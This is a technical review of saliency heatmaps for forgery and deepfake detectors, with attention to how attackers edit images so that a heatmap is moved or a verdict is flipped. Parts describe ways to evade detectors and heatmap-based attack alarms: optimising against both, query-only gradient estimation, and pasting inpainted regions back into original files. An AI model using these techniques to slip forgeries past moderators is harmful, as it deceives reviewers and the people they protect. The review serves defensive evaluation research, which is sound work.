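# Robustness of saliency explanations to adversarial edits in image forensics and content moderation

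## How forensic heatmaps are made and what an attacker may want from them

Image forensics is the practice of establishing whether a photograph or video is authentic. Forensic classifiers, or detectors, now do much of this work. These models classify their input as authentic, edited or generated. Online platforms use similar classifiers for content moderation, to flag material that their rules ban. Developers often present the result with a heatmap, an overlay that shows how much each part of the input supposedly influenced it. Reviewers tend to read the coloured areas as reasons for the result. Anyone who wants to get a forgery past reviewers, or to get a correct flag overturned, therefore has a motive to tamper with the heatmap as well as the classifier's score.

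Suppose a buyer on an online marketplace asks for a refund and attaches a photograph of a cracked vase. The detector gives 0.97 for "fake", and the heatmap is red over the crack. A moderator must decide whether to refuse the refund, and will have to defend a refusal if the buyer appeals. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov et al., 2026) studies detectors for this setting and argues that a moderator cannot show a bare score to anyone or cite it in an appeal. The heatmap gives the moderator something to show, but it indicates only that the detector's score depends in some measurable way on the pixels around the crack, which does not establish that someone painted the crack in.

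### Scores, heatmaps and forgery masks

Detectors of AI-generated images typically return only a confidence score, as Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-Generated Images*. That score is computed from a logit, the raw number the network gives a class before a final function converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. A moderation classifier usually has one logit for each category of banned content.

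A heatmap can explain either a detector's raw logit or the probability computed from it, and the choice affects the heatmap. Kuturin and colleagues use the logit for every method they test. One reason to prefer the logit is that a gradient taken from the probability almost vanishes where the detector is most confident. The sigmoid function, which usually converts the logit to a probability $p$, has slope $p(1-p)$, so at $p = 0.9999$ a small change in the logit changes the probability by only about a ten-thousandth as much.

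Poletti and colleagues represent a heatmap as a matrix the same size as the image, with larger values for pixels that matter more. Software then rescales the values for display. Under min-max scaling, one of the methods they list, the software subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range, so the largest value always becomes 1 and appears in full red. As a result, a map in which no pixel matters much can look the same as one in which a single region determines the verdict.

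A forgery mask looks like a heatmap, but it is the direct output of a model trained to mark edited pixels. *Multi-axis Analysis of Image Manipulation Localization* (2026) describes a task in which the model assigns every pixel a probability of belonging to a manipulated region, and evaluators compare the result with a record of where the edit was. In *Order within Chaos* (2026), pixels above 0.5 form the mask, and the highest value in the probability map is the score for the whole image. A heatmap, by contrast, is made after the detector has scored the whole image, by a second procedure that estimates which parts contributed to the score.

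A mask can mark the wrong part of an image as forged. According to *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026), models trained on pasted-in objects marked the untouched subject of a photograph as the forgery when the background was the fake part. A heatmap can make the same mistake, and it can also misrepresent what the detector relied on.

Some systems use explanation heatmaps to locate forgeries. *Weakly-supervised Localization of Manipulated Image Regions Using Multi-resolution Learned Features* (2025) combines the heatmaps of a whole-image detector with object outlines from a separate segmentation model and treats the result as a forgery mask, without using pixel labels. This works only to the extent that the detector's score depends on the edited pixels, which is in dispute.

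### Heatmaps from gradients

The simplest heatmap comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Write $S_c(I)$ for the score a model gives class $c$ on image $I$. Close to one particular image $I_0$ the score behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixels, and the weights are the gradient

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max_{\text{colour}} \left|w_{ij,\text{colour}}\right|.$$

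The value $M_{ij}$ at each pixel is the largest absolute weight among its colour channels. Bright pixels are those where the smallest change moves the score the most. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so a pixel whose brightening would raise the "fake" score looks the same as one whose brightening would lower it.

The gradient at a single point can also mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises $f$ from 0 to 1, but $f$ is flat beyond $x = 1$, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero and attributes none of the rise to $x$. The paper proposes integrated gradients, which averages the gradients along a straight line from a baseline image (often plain black) to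 the real one, then multiplies the result, pixel by pixel, by the difference between the two images. The values in the map then sum to the difference between the two images' scores.

Grad-CAM moves the calculation away from the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the last convolutional layer of the network, whose output is a stack of small grids, called channels, each of which records how strongly some learned pattern appears at each place in the image. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at cell $(i,j)$, $y^c$ the logit for class $c$, and $Z$ the number of cells. Then

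$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

The first formula gives each channel a single weight, the average effect of its activations on the logit. The second adds up the weighted channels and sets every negative cell to zero. The resulting heatmap is coarse (14 by 14 cells for the networks in the original paper), and software stretches it to the size of the photograph.

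A 2×2 grid with two channels is enough to see what happens. Let the channel weights be 0.5 and −0.2:

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} - 0.2\begin{pmatrix}0&5\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top-right cell lowers the score by as much as the top-left cell raises it. In the finished heatmap, the top-right cell is blank and looks identical to the bottom-right cell, where neither channel was active.

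Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative values because those cells probably belong to other categories in the picture. That makes sense for a photograph of a cat beside a dog, but a forgery detector often has only two classes. The other category is then "authentic", so the blank areas of a "fake" heatmap may hold the strongest evidence against the verdict. The same paper recovers this evidence by reversing the sign of the gradients and repeating the calculation. In the example this gives $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$, a map of whatever lowers the score, which a moderator shown only the usual map would not see.

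### Heatmaps from changed inputs

Perturbation methods do without gradients. They change parts of the input and record how the score moves. Occlusion, the oldest of them here, goes back to Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, who slid a grey square across a photograph and noted the classifier's output at every position. If $I_p$ is the image with the square at position $p$, the map is

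$$O(p) = S_c(I) - S_c(I_p).$$

A large positive value means that covering the spot substantially lowered the class score. In one of their photographs, hiding a Pomeranian's face sharply lowered the probability of that breed, and the network predicted "tennis ball" instead because the ball was still visible. Occlusion keeps the sign that Grad-CAM discards, so $O(p)$ is negative when the covered area was holding the "fake" score down. The method requires one run of the detector per position.

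Three later methods compute the map differently. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) dims the image under many random masks and averages the masks, weighting each one by the score its masked image receives. LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random sets of patches, and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. The linear model's weights become the map. SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), assigns each part of the input its average contribution to the score over all the orders in which the parts could be added.

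*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) treats all four as part of a family of 26 methods that differ in how they remove a part of the input, which output they watch, and how they summarize the changes as one number per part. Removing a part is awkward in forensics because whatever fills the gap is itself an edit, and forgery detectors are trained to react to edits. For this reason, *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection* (Tsigos, Apostolidis et al., 2024) avoids blanking and blurring when testing heatmaps, citing earlier work in which such fillers distorted faces and could make a deepfake detector more accurate.

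Different explanation methods can disagree about a detector even without an attacker, so two conflicting heatmaps are weak evidence of tampering. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate such disagreement with the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients assigns the whole result to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path from baseline to input. Averaging over orderings, as SHAP does, gives each input one half. They call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. Poletti and colleagues compared 16 methods on actual detectors, using 100 generated images. Grad-CAM and its relatives produced very similar maps, with cosine similarities around 0.8 or higher, while SHAP and occlusion produced maps unlike the rest.

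### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model's score depends on, and plausible to the extent that it matches what a person would expect to see marked. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who mistakes a convincing explanation of a prediction about reoffending for the model's actual reasoning, a case where a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

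Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of a map that is faithful but not plausible. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then mistook a husky with snow behind it for a wolf, and the LIME map marked the snow. Someone who expected the map to mark the animal's muzzle would think it had failed, although it correctly showed the classifier's fault. For the cracked vase, a programmer could easily make a map that is plausible but not faithful by colouring in whatever object sits nearest the centre of the photograph, without running the forgery detector. The moderator would see red on the vase, as expected, but learn nothing about the verdict.

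Comparing a heatmap with the true location of an edit does not measure faithfulness. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a car partly by the road beneath it. A map that marks the road is then correct, but it will score poorly against a box drawn around the car. They propose deleting the marked pixels and measuring how the network's score changes. Poletti and colleagues instead measure agreement with human viewers and treat the faithfulness of their methods as established by the original publications. That is a large assumption, because the original tests used photographs of everyday objects, and in the Grad-CAM paper's own check, the rank correlation between its maps and occlusion maps was 0.254. Jacovi and Goldberg expect faithfulness to come in degrees and to vary with the model and the task. If they are right, a result on dogs and cars has to be tested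 again on forgeries.

A heatmap cannot show every true explanation of a verdict. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the presence or absence of patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the cue is everywhere in the image. Kuturin and colleagues similarly describe the evidence for synthesis as a statistic spread over the frame. In such cases, the software still rescales the map and colors some cell red.

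### Three things an attacker may want

An attacker may want to change the heatmap without changing the verdict. In this verdict-preserving attack, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$, too small to notice, that keeps the classification of $I + \delta$ the same but moves the heatmap away from the original or towards a picture of the attacker's choosing. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a photograph that the classifier labels "dog" before and after the change, with a drastically different explanation. On the marketplace, the vase would still score 0.97, but the red area of the heatmap would be on an empty stretch of wall. The moderator might well conclude that the detector had made a mistake, and pay.

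Researchers disagree about what a successful attack of this kind proves about the heatmap method. Jacovi and Goldberg identify an assumption behind much of the literature, that if two nearly identical inputs get the same decision, the model reached both decisions in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) object that the altered image may contain new and stronger features for the same label in another place. The moved heatmap would then accurately explain the decision on the altered image. This dispute hardly matters to the moderator, who sees the wall highlighted either way, but it matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to repair the heatmap method or the detector.

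A more ambitious attacker wants to change the verdict and also keep the edit from showing on the heatmap. The vase now passes as authentic, and a moderator who checks the heatmap anyway sees nothing highlighted in the region that caused the error. Subramanya and colleagues pursue this aim with an adversarial patch, a small block of pixels optimised to force a wrong label. They add a penalty to the optimisation for any heat inside the block. Their own objection does not apply here, because the attacker can alter only the patch, so the cause of the wrong label must lie there.

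The attacker's last aim is to remove the cue the detector actually relies on, regardless of what the heatmap shows. Suppose the crack came from an inpainting tool, which fills a chosen region with generated content. Many such tools compress and rebuild the entire photograph, which leaves a faint change throughout the image called an autoencoder artefact. If the detector responds to that artefact, the attacker can cut the crack out of the tool's output and paste it into the original file, so that every other pixel is genuine again. *Multi-axis Analysis of Image Manipulation Localization* mentions the same operation as a way to clean up test data. The crack is still fake, but most of the signal the detector was measuring is gone. A heatmap computed afterwards could be faithful to the detector and still not highlight the crack.

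### What the attacker knows

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and slides by Vassilev on the institute's site divide knowledge into white-box, grey-box and black-box. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients through the detector and, where the method allows it, through the heatmap. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know that a platform runs a particular network with Grad-CAM but have no copy of the weights. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. Subramanya and colleagues also mention attackers who alter the model's own parameters, but set that threat aside. It is a different problem because the attacker needs a way into the platform's systems.

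An attacker with query-only access can still estimate a gradient if the detector returns numerical scores. The attacker adds random noise to one copy of the image, subtracts the same noise from another, compares the two scores, and averages the results over many random draws. Tsigos and colleagues use this routine, called natural evolution strategies, as a testing tool. An outsider who can query the scores can also compute much the same RISE or occlusion heatmap the moderator will see, because those methods need only the detector's outputs. Grad-CAM needs the network's activations and gradients, so an outsider sees its map only if the platform displays it. An attacker can paste a generated crack back into the original photograph without any queries, but must then guess which cue the detector uses.

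## The case for heatmaps as evidence and as a warning of attack

Defenders of heatmaps usually start with the person who has to act on a verdict. A moderator cannot check a bare score or defend it in an appeal, but can zoom in on a region that a heatmap marks. Tsigos and colleagues expect explanations to raise users' trust in deepfake detectors, which are classifiers that look for faces swapped or altered by software, and to give clues about how the forger worked. They want maps for "fake" verdicts in particular, because a map for a "real" verdict would mark a few regions as unmanipulated when a viewer would expect the whole image to be.

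Developers still build on this idea. In *Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations*, Fatima, Khan and Behzad (2025) present a detector with calibrated probabilities and "actionable heatmaps", and test it on dark, heavily compressed footage like that from surveillance cameras. *Why Fake?* (2026) reports that most work on explaining deepfake detectors relies on Grad-CAM and similar maps, but finds that they give limited insight into a model's reasoning.

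Heatmaps might also warn of an attack. When a forger adds faint noise to a fake so that it passes as authentic, the noise changes what the detector's score depends on, so the heatmap may look odd. A reviewer or a second program could then notice tampering that the score alone would not reveal. Both uses require a heatmap that reflects the detector's behaviour, and researchers have tried to measure how well heatmaps do this for deepfakes.

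### Scoring a map by attacking the regions it marks

Tsigos and colleagues at CERTH, a research centre in Thessaloniki, score a heatmap by attacking the places it marks. They use FaceForensics++, a standard collection of 1,000 genuine videos and 4,000 fakes. Two of its four kinds of fake replace a face (DeepFakes and FaceSwap) and two alter expressions (Face2Face and NeuralTextures). They test the heatmaps on 1,270 frames of each kind.

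Software divides each frame into about 50 segments of similar pixels and ranks them by average heat. It then uses natural evolution strategies, the query-based routine described earlier, to add faint noise to only the top one, two or three segments and push the detector towards "real". If the map marks what the score depends on, this noise should change the verdict, so a good map leaves the detector with low accuracy.

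LIME did best. On DeepFakes frames, the detector's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 73.5% with noise in LIME's top segment, and to 24.5% with noise in its top three. With noise in RISE's top three segments, accuracy was still 68.6%, so the location of the noise clearly matters. It is harder to tell how much credit LIME deserves, because it builds its map from the same segments that the test attacks, whereas the evaluators have to average the other methods' maps over those segments. The study also did not test noise in three random segments, which would show how far accuracy falls without any map.

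The ranking also depends on the test. An older framework by Gowrisankar and Thing computes the map on the genuine version of a frame and then attacks the same regions in the fake. When Tsigos and colleagues ran both frameworks on the same 150 frames of each kind of fake, the older one ranked SOBOL first on three of the four kinds and LIME last on DeepFakes. SOBOL estimates how much of the variation in the score each region accounts for under random masking. They prefer their own test because it examines the map a user would see after a "fake" verdict. That is a fair reason, but it does not show that LIME is the best method for every detector, and they tested only one.

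Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris (2025), in *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors*, then used the same kind of attack to make the maps. Perturbation methods usually cover parts of the image with grey or blurred patches, which can change the detector's score by themselves. To avoid this, they make a faintly noisy copy of the whole frame and optimise it until the detector classifies it as "real". When LIME removes a segment, the software replaces it with the matching segment of the noisy copy. The result looks unchanged to a person.

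The table gives the detector's accuracy (lower is better) after an attack on the top three segments, first for the ordinary version of each method and then for the modified one.

| Method | DeepFakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 0.978 | 0.977 | 0.982 | 0.924 |
| LIME | 0.245 → 0.205 | 0.484 → 0.392 | 0.559 → 0.378 | 0.197 → 0.056 |
| SHAP | 0.450 → 0.249 | 0.637 → 0.482 | 0.543 → 0.430 | 0.344 → 0.129 |
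| SOBOL | 0.490 → 0.383 | 0.512 → 0.555 | 0.574 → 0.506 | 0.313 → 0.152 |
| RISE | 0.686 → 0.618 | 0.622 → 0.784 | 0.734 → 0.830 | 0.513 → 0.322 |

Across all settings, the change lowered accuracy under LIME by a further 10.5 percentage points on average and by 18.5 at most. RISE got worse on Face2Face and FaceSwap. Each LIME map took 20.8 seconds instead of 4.4, which matters to a platform with a long queue.

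The test risks circularity because natural evolution strategies both make the maps and score them. The 2025 paper answers that the two attacks do not overlap, because one adds noise to the whole frame and the other only to the top segments. The attacks do differ in where they add noise, but both still favour segments where this kind of noise works well. A segment with a badly blended jawline could strongly affect the score yet resist faint noise, and it would then rank low in the map without any penalty in the test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a closer match between map and test.

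### Showing the edit that would change the verdict

Even an accurate heatmap may mark a patch of skin that looks normal to a reviewer. Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2026), in *Counter-DECEIVR*, call the heatmap "a poor final explanation" for this reason, and note that detectors increasingly rely on fine traces that have no particular location. They propose showing the reviewer a counterfactual, an edited version of the suspect image that the detector classifies as real. The edit should be small, visible and realistic. A reviewer who sees the verdict change when the software redraws the mouth learns more about the mouth than a heatmap would show.

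Their system uses FLUX.1-dev, an existing image generator that turns noise into pictures along nearly straight paths. The software first runs the generator backwards, from a compressed version of the suspect image to noise. It then runs forwards in 28 steps. The early steps head straight back to the original image. From a chosen step onwards, the software estimates what the finished picture would look like, passes the estimate through the deepfake detector, and computes the gradient $g$ of a loss that falls as the detector moves towards "real". Each of these later steps has the form

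$$X_{t+dt} = X_t + \hat u^M_t\,dt - M \odot \xi_t\,\lVert \hat u_t\,dt\rVert\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}.$$

Here $X_t$ is the compressed image at time $t$, and $\hat u_t$ is the direction in which the generator would move it. $M$ is the detector's Grad-CAM map for the original image, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies cell by cell. The blended direction $\hat u^M_t$ follows the generator where $M$ is high and leads back to the original image where $M$ is low. The last term pushes the image towards "real". Its strength $\xi_t$ falls from 0.1 to 0.05, so the push is never more than a tenth as long as the generator's step, and it almost vanishes where $M$ is low.

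Ntrougkas and colleagues compared runs with and without the Grad-CAM mask. The edits changed the detector's verdict in 99.8% of cases with the mask and in every case without it. The masked images stayed closer to the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.963 against 0.866, where 1 means identical. The masked edits also scored higher on COUT, at 0.815 against 0.617. To compute COUT, evaluators copy the edited pixels into the original image, most-changed first, and track how quickly the detector's score for "real" overtakes its score for the fake class. COUT runs from −1 to 1, and a high value means that a small part of the edit causes most of the change in the detector's scores. The strongest rival method on the same detector and dataset, a fine-tuned version of the generator Stable Diffusion, had a COUT of 0.437.

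The changed verdict comes from the edit itself, not from passing the fake through the generator. When the software rebuilds the image without guidance from the detector, the verdict never changes.

The mask in the equation puts the edit in the red regions, so a reviewer who sees the edit and the heatmap coincide has one piece of evidence rather than two. The success rate still suggests that changes concentrated in the marked regions are enough to overturn most verdicts. But the mask is soft, and the software adjusts every map to an average value of 0.5, so a map in which no region matters much would permit as much editing overall as a map with one decisive region.

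The comparison also does not establish that Grad-CAM chose the right places. Almost any mask that keeps part of the image close to the original will make the whole image more similar to the original, and it could also raise COUT, which rewards concentrated edits. Running the method with a random mask or an inverted Grad-CAM map would show how much of the benefit comes from Grad-CAM's choice of regions rather than from using any mask, but Ntrougkas and colleagues report neither test. If an attacker has moved the heatmap, as *eXIAA* (2025) does on ordinary photographs, the counterfactual would tend to edit the wrong place.

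When the guided phase starts very early, the software largely redraws the marked region, and in one example a pair of glasses disappears. Ntrougkas and colleagues attribute this to the generator's bias toward typical faces rather than to the detector's evidence. The method also needs the detector's gradients, so an outside fact-checker could not run it on a commercial detector that returns only scores.

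### Using the heatmap as an alarm

The idea that an unusual heatmap can reveal an attack predates its use on deepfakes. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map*, reasoned that Grad-CAM centres on the main object in an untouched photograph but may centre elsewhere after an attack. They blended the heatmap into the photograph, ran the classifier again, and treated a changed label as a sign of tampering. With a strong blend, this method detected 68.4% of one-step attacks on one network, but the label also changed for about 30% of clean photographs.

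Ye and colleagues got better results by also subtracting the photograph's average brightness. Their figures suggest that this step accounted for most of the detection. Brightness correction alone caught 82.8% of the one-step attacks and 63.8% of a stronger kind of attack. Blending in a little of the heatmap left the first figure unchanged and raised the second to 69.6%. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) illustrated the original intuition with a chest X-ray, where random noise left the heatmap on the key regions but an attack disrupted it.

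*XAI-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* (Pinhasov, Lapid and colleagues, 2024) brought the idea to forensics by training a second classifier, the alarm, to recognize heatmaps produced under attack. The system crops the face from a video frame and passes it to a deepfake detector. If the detector returns "fake", the process stops. If it returns "authentic", the system computes a heatmap for that verdict and feeds both the face and the heatmap to ResNet-50, a standard image network that converts them into lists of features. Two further layers use these features to classify the face as attacked or unattacked. Adding the alarm does not change the original detector.

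The tests of the alarm used two detectors, one based on XceptionNet and one on EfficientNet, with 50 FaceForensics++ videos for training and 10 for testing. The attacks were very effective against the unprotected detectors. For instance, projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps along the gradient, reduced the share of fake frames that EfficientNet recognised from 96.6% to zero. The alarm was trained only on PGD, then tested on PGD and four other attacks, two of which needed only queries.

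The plain gradient, the simplest heatmap, performed best, with an average accuracy of 87.46% across both detectors and all five attacks. Accuracy varied widely, however. For EfficientNet, the alarm reached 99.6% on PGD but only 62.3% on Square, a query-only attack that changes random square blocks. The test set was also narrow, since its thousands of frames came from only ten videos.

To test what the heatmaps contributed, Pinhasov and colleagues replaced them with black images at test time. For plain-gradient heatmaps, accuracy on PGD attacks fell from 99.6% to 89.2% for EfficientNet and from 90.6% to 53.1% for XceptionNet. They take this as proof that the heatmaps are pivotal, but the EfficientNet result suggests that the face alone carried most of the information. The test probably exaggerates the heatmaps' value for XceptionNet too, because the alarm was not trained on black heatmaps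 and may have handled them poorly. A fair comparison would use an alarm trained on faces alone, which they did not build.

Other methods detect attacks without heatmaps. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, smoothed each image with a small filter and measured how far the detector's logit moved. On the best of six detectors, this separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.98, depending on the attack. AUROC is the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing. The signal collapsed under JPEG compression at quality 70, which a forger can easily apply. Pinhasov and colleagues do not report how well their alarm works on attacked frames after such compression.

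The heatmap alarm also lost accuracy when Pinhasov and colleagues moved it to a new detector. When they trained it on EfficientNet's heatmaps and used it with XceptionNet, its accuracy fell from 89.8% to 80.9% with plain gradients, and from 90.3% to 66.0% with guided backpropagation, a variant that keeps only positive gradients. The paper reports better transfer in the other direction, but those figures are hard to trust because all four results for the one-step attack are identical, to two decimal places, to the results for XceptionNet without transfer. A platform that updates its detector will probably need to retrain the alarm.

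### Attackers who know about the alarm

This kind of alarm works best when the attacker has optimised the image against the detector and ignored the heatmap. An attacker who knows about the alarm can optimise against both. Pinhasov and colleagues tested this kind of attack in two ways.

In the first test, the attacker had full access and looked for noise that would make the detector return "authentic" and the alarm "unattacked". PGD, a multi-step attack, succeeded almost every time, and the defence caught 0.00% of frames for XceptionNet and 0.16% for EfficientNet. EfficientNet's alarm still caught 88.5% when the attacker took a single step, but a determined attacker has no reason to limit the attack to one step.

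In the second test, the attacker did not use the alarm and only tried to change the verdict while keeping the heatmap close to the original. This defeated the XceptionNet version, which caught about 0.2% of frames, but the EfficientNet version caught more than 98%. So knowing that a platform checks heatmaps is not always enough to evade the check, and an attacker may need the alarm itself.

Pinhasov and colleagues reply that an informed attacker with this access is unrealistic, because someone who uploads a video to a social network does not know which models the network runs. They recommend offering the system only through an interface that hides its internals. Their argument is somewhat convincing for a casual forger but less so for a persistent one, because two of the five attacks in their study needed only the detector's outputs. If the interface also reveals when the alarm has gone off,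 the attacker can probe the alarm in a similar way.

An earlier alarm failed even against an attacker who didn't use knowledge of how it worked. AmI, a 2018 defence for face recognition, strengthened the neurons associated with features such as the eyes and nose and flagged any face whose predicted identity then changed. It used no heatmap, but like heatmap-based alarms it assumed that an attack makes a network rely on the wrong things. Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, made strong attacks on the undefended network, without accounting for the alarm, and repeated this until one fooled the network without being flagged. This took a median of 25 attempts. AmI caught none of the resulting images but wrongly flagged 9.9% of clean ones.

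Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, later found that AmI's published accuracy depended on tuning one setting separately for each attack. At the default setting, AmI caught 19% of one type of attack, compared with the published 97%. They also generated 6,705 images with Carlini's code, three of which fooled both the network and AmI at the default setting. A different setting caught those three, but it also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 images that the network still classified correctly, which Ma and Ye count as benign, so it would be of little use to a moderator.

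Two of Pinhasov's co-authors have since moved away from the argument about access. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) write that assuming the attacker doesn't know about the alarm "likely does not align with real-world scenarios". *GraphRectify* (2026) also requires tests against informed attackers, because they have often bypassed alarms that looked reliable. Lapid and colleagues' alarms detected ordinary attacks perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. When attacks targeted both the classifier and the alarm, the average AUROC fell to about 0.13 on one dataset and 0.00 on two others, which means the alarms rated attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones.

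They then retrained the alarms on these informed attacks, and the averages recovered to between 0.98 and 0.99. Fainter attacks were harder to catch, and up to 17% of them went undetected when the alarm was set to flag 5% of clean images. The recovery after retraining is the best answer that defenders of heatmap alarms have, but the retrained alarms took only the image as input, and the experiments used everyday objects and house numbers rather than deepfakes.

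## Moving the heatmap while the verdict stays the same

Pinhasov and colleagues' alarm checks only images that the detector has classified as authentic, so a forger who alters the heatmap but keeps the verdict at "fake" would never trigger it.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) introduced this kind of attack on classifiers of ordinary photographs in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) then showed that the attacker can also choose the picture the heatmap displays, in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*.

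### What the attacker optimises

Write $h(x)$ for the heatmap of image $x$ and $\delta$ for the attacker's change. Ghorbani and colleagues state the problem as

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(h(x),\,h(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon,\quad \text{label}(x+\delta)=\text{label}(x).$$

The attack looks for an edit that maximises $D$, the difference between the heatmaps of the original and edited images. The edit must keep every pixel value within $\varepsilon$ of the original, so that a viewer sees no difference, and must leave the verdict unchanged. *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* tests three versions of $D$. Maximising the first reduces the heat in the pixels that were hottest, maximising the second moves the heat's centre of mass as far as possible, and maximising the third, targeted version concentrates heat in a region the attacker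 chooses. In the paper's targeted example, the heat moves from a trailer truck to the cloud above it while the label remains "trailer truck".

The attacks targeted three kinds of map on 512 ImageNet photographs: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image. All three could be moved, though integrated gradients changed least. The attacks altered the maps clearly more than random noise did, but the effect of noise was also surprisingly large. Randomly shifting every pixel up or down by 8 brightness levels left, on average, less than 30% of a map's 1,000 hottest pixels in the top 1,000.

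That figure exaggerates the visible damage from random noise. Ghorbani and colleagues add that random noise hardly changed the overall shape of the maps, and that the shift in the centre of mass tracked visible changes better than pixel overlap did. In *Quantifying True Robustness*, Burger (2025) similarly objects that standard similarity measures for explanations of text classifiers ignore whether a substituted word is a synonym, so they overstate how well an attack has worked.

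Dombrowski and colleagues replace "as different as possible" with a target map $h^t$. With $g(x)$ for the network's full list of class probabilities, the attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert h(x+\delta)-h^t\rVert^2+\gamma\,\lVert g(x+\delta)-g(x)\rVert^2 .$$

The first term pulls the heatmap towards the target, and the second keeps every class probability near its old value, which is stricter than keeping the label. The number $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms. In one demonstration, the target was a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated", and the resulting heatmap displayed them. The main test attacked 100 photographs for each of six explanation methods, using the heatmap of another photograph as the target. No label changed, and the output typically moved by about 0.001.

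*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists Grad-CAM among the methods these two papers defeated, but neither paper attacked it. This matters for forensics, where Grad-CAM is the usual choice.

### Why a tiny change can turn the map

A function of two inputs shows the mechanism:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+0.01\sin(100\,x_2),\qquad \nabla f=\big(1,\ \cos(100\,x_2)\big).$$

At $x_2=0$ the gradient is $(1,1)$, so the two inputs look equally important. Moving $x_2$ to $\pi/100$, about 0.031, leaves $f$ unchanged because the sine is zero at both points, but the gradient becomes $(1,-1)$. A signed heatmap would now show $x_2$ counting against the verdict. If $x_2$ were a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, the change would be about 8 brightness levels out of 255.

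A heatmap that drops the gradient's sign, such as the one Simonyan and colleagues proposed, would look the same at both ends of this move but quite different halfway. At $x_2\approx 0.016$ the gradient is $(1,0)$, so $x_2$ vanishes from the map, though $f$ has risen by only 0.01.

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. Take all the images that give the network exactly the same output. They form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short walk along it turns the gradient a long way while the output stays fixed. For a network with smooth activations, they prove that

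$$\lVert h(p)-h(p_0)\rVert\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\;d(p,p_0)\;\le\;\beta\,C\;d(p,p_0).$$

Here $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $d$ is the distance between the two images along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature nearby. $C$ depends on the network's weights, and $\beta$ controls how abruptly its neurons switch on. In the example above, the largest curvature is 100 and $d$ is about 0.038, so the bound is 3.8, but the scaled gradient changes by only 1.4. If the function were $x_1+0.1\sin(10\,x_2)$, the curvature would be 10, and the attacker would have to move $x_2$ ten times as far to flip the sign.

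Most image networks use ReLU neurons, which make the surface a set of flat pieces that meet at creases. The gradient is constant within a piece and jumps at a crease. The second derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the attacker's optimiser has no gradient to use for changing the heatmap. During the search, both teams replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta x})$. They then tested the finished image on the original network.

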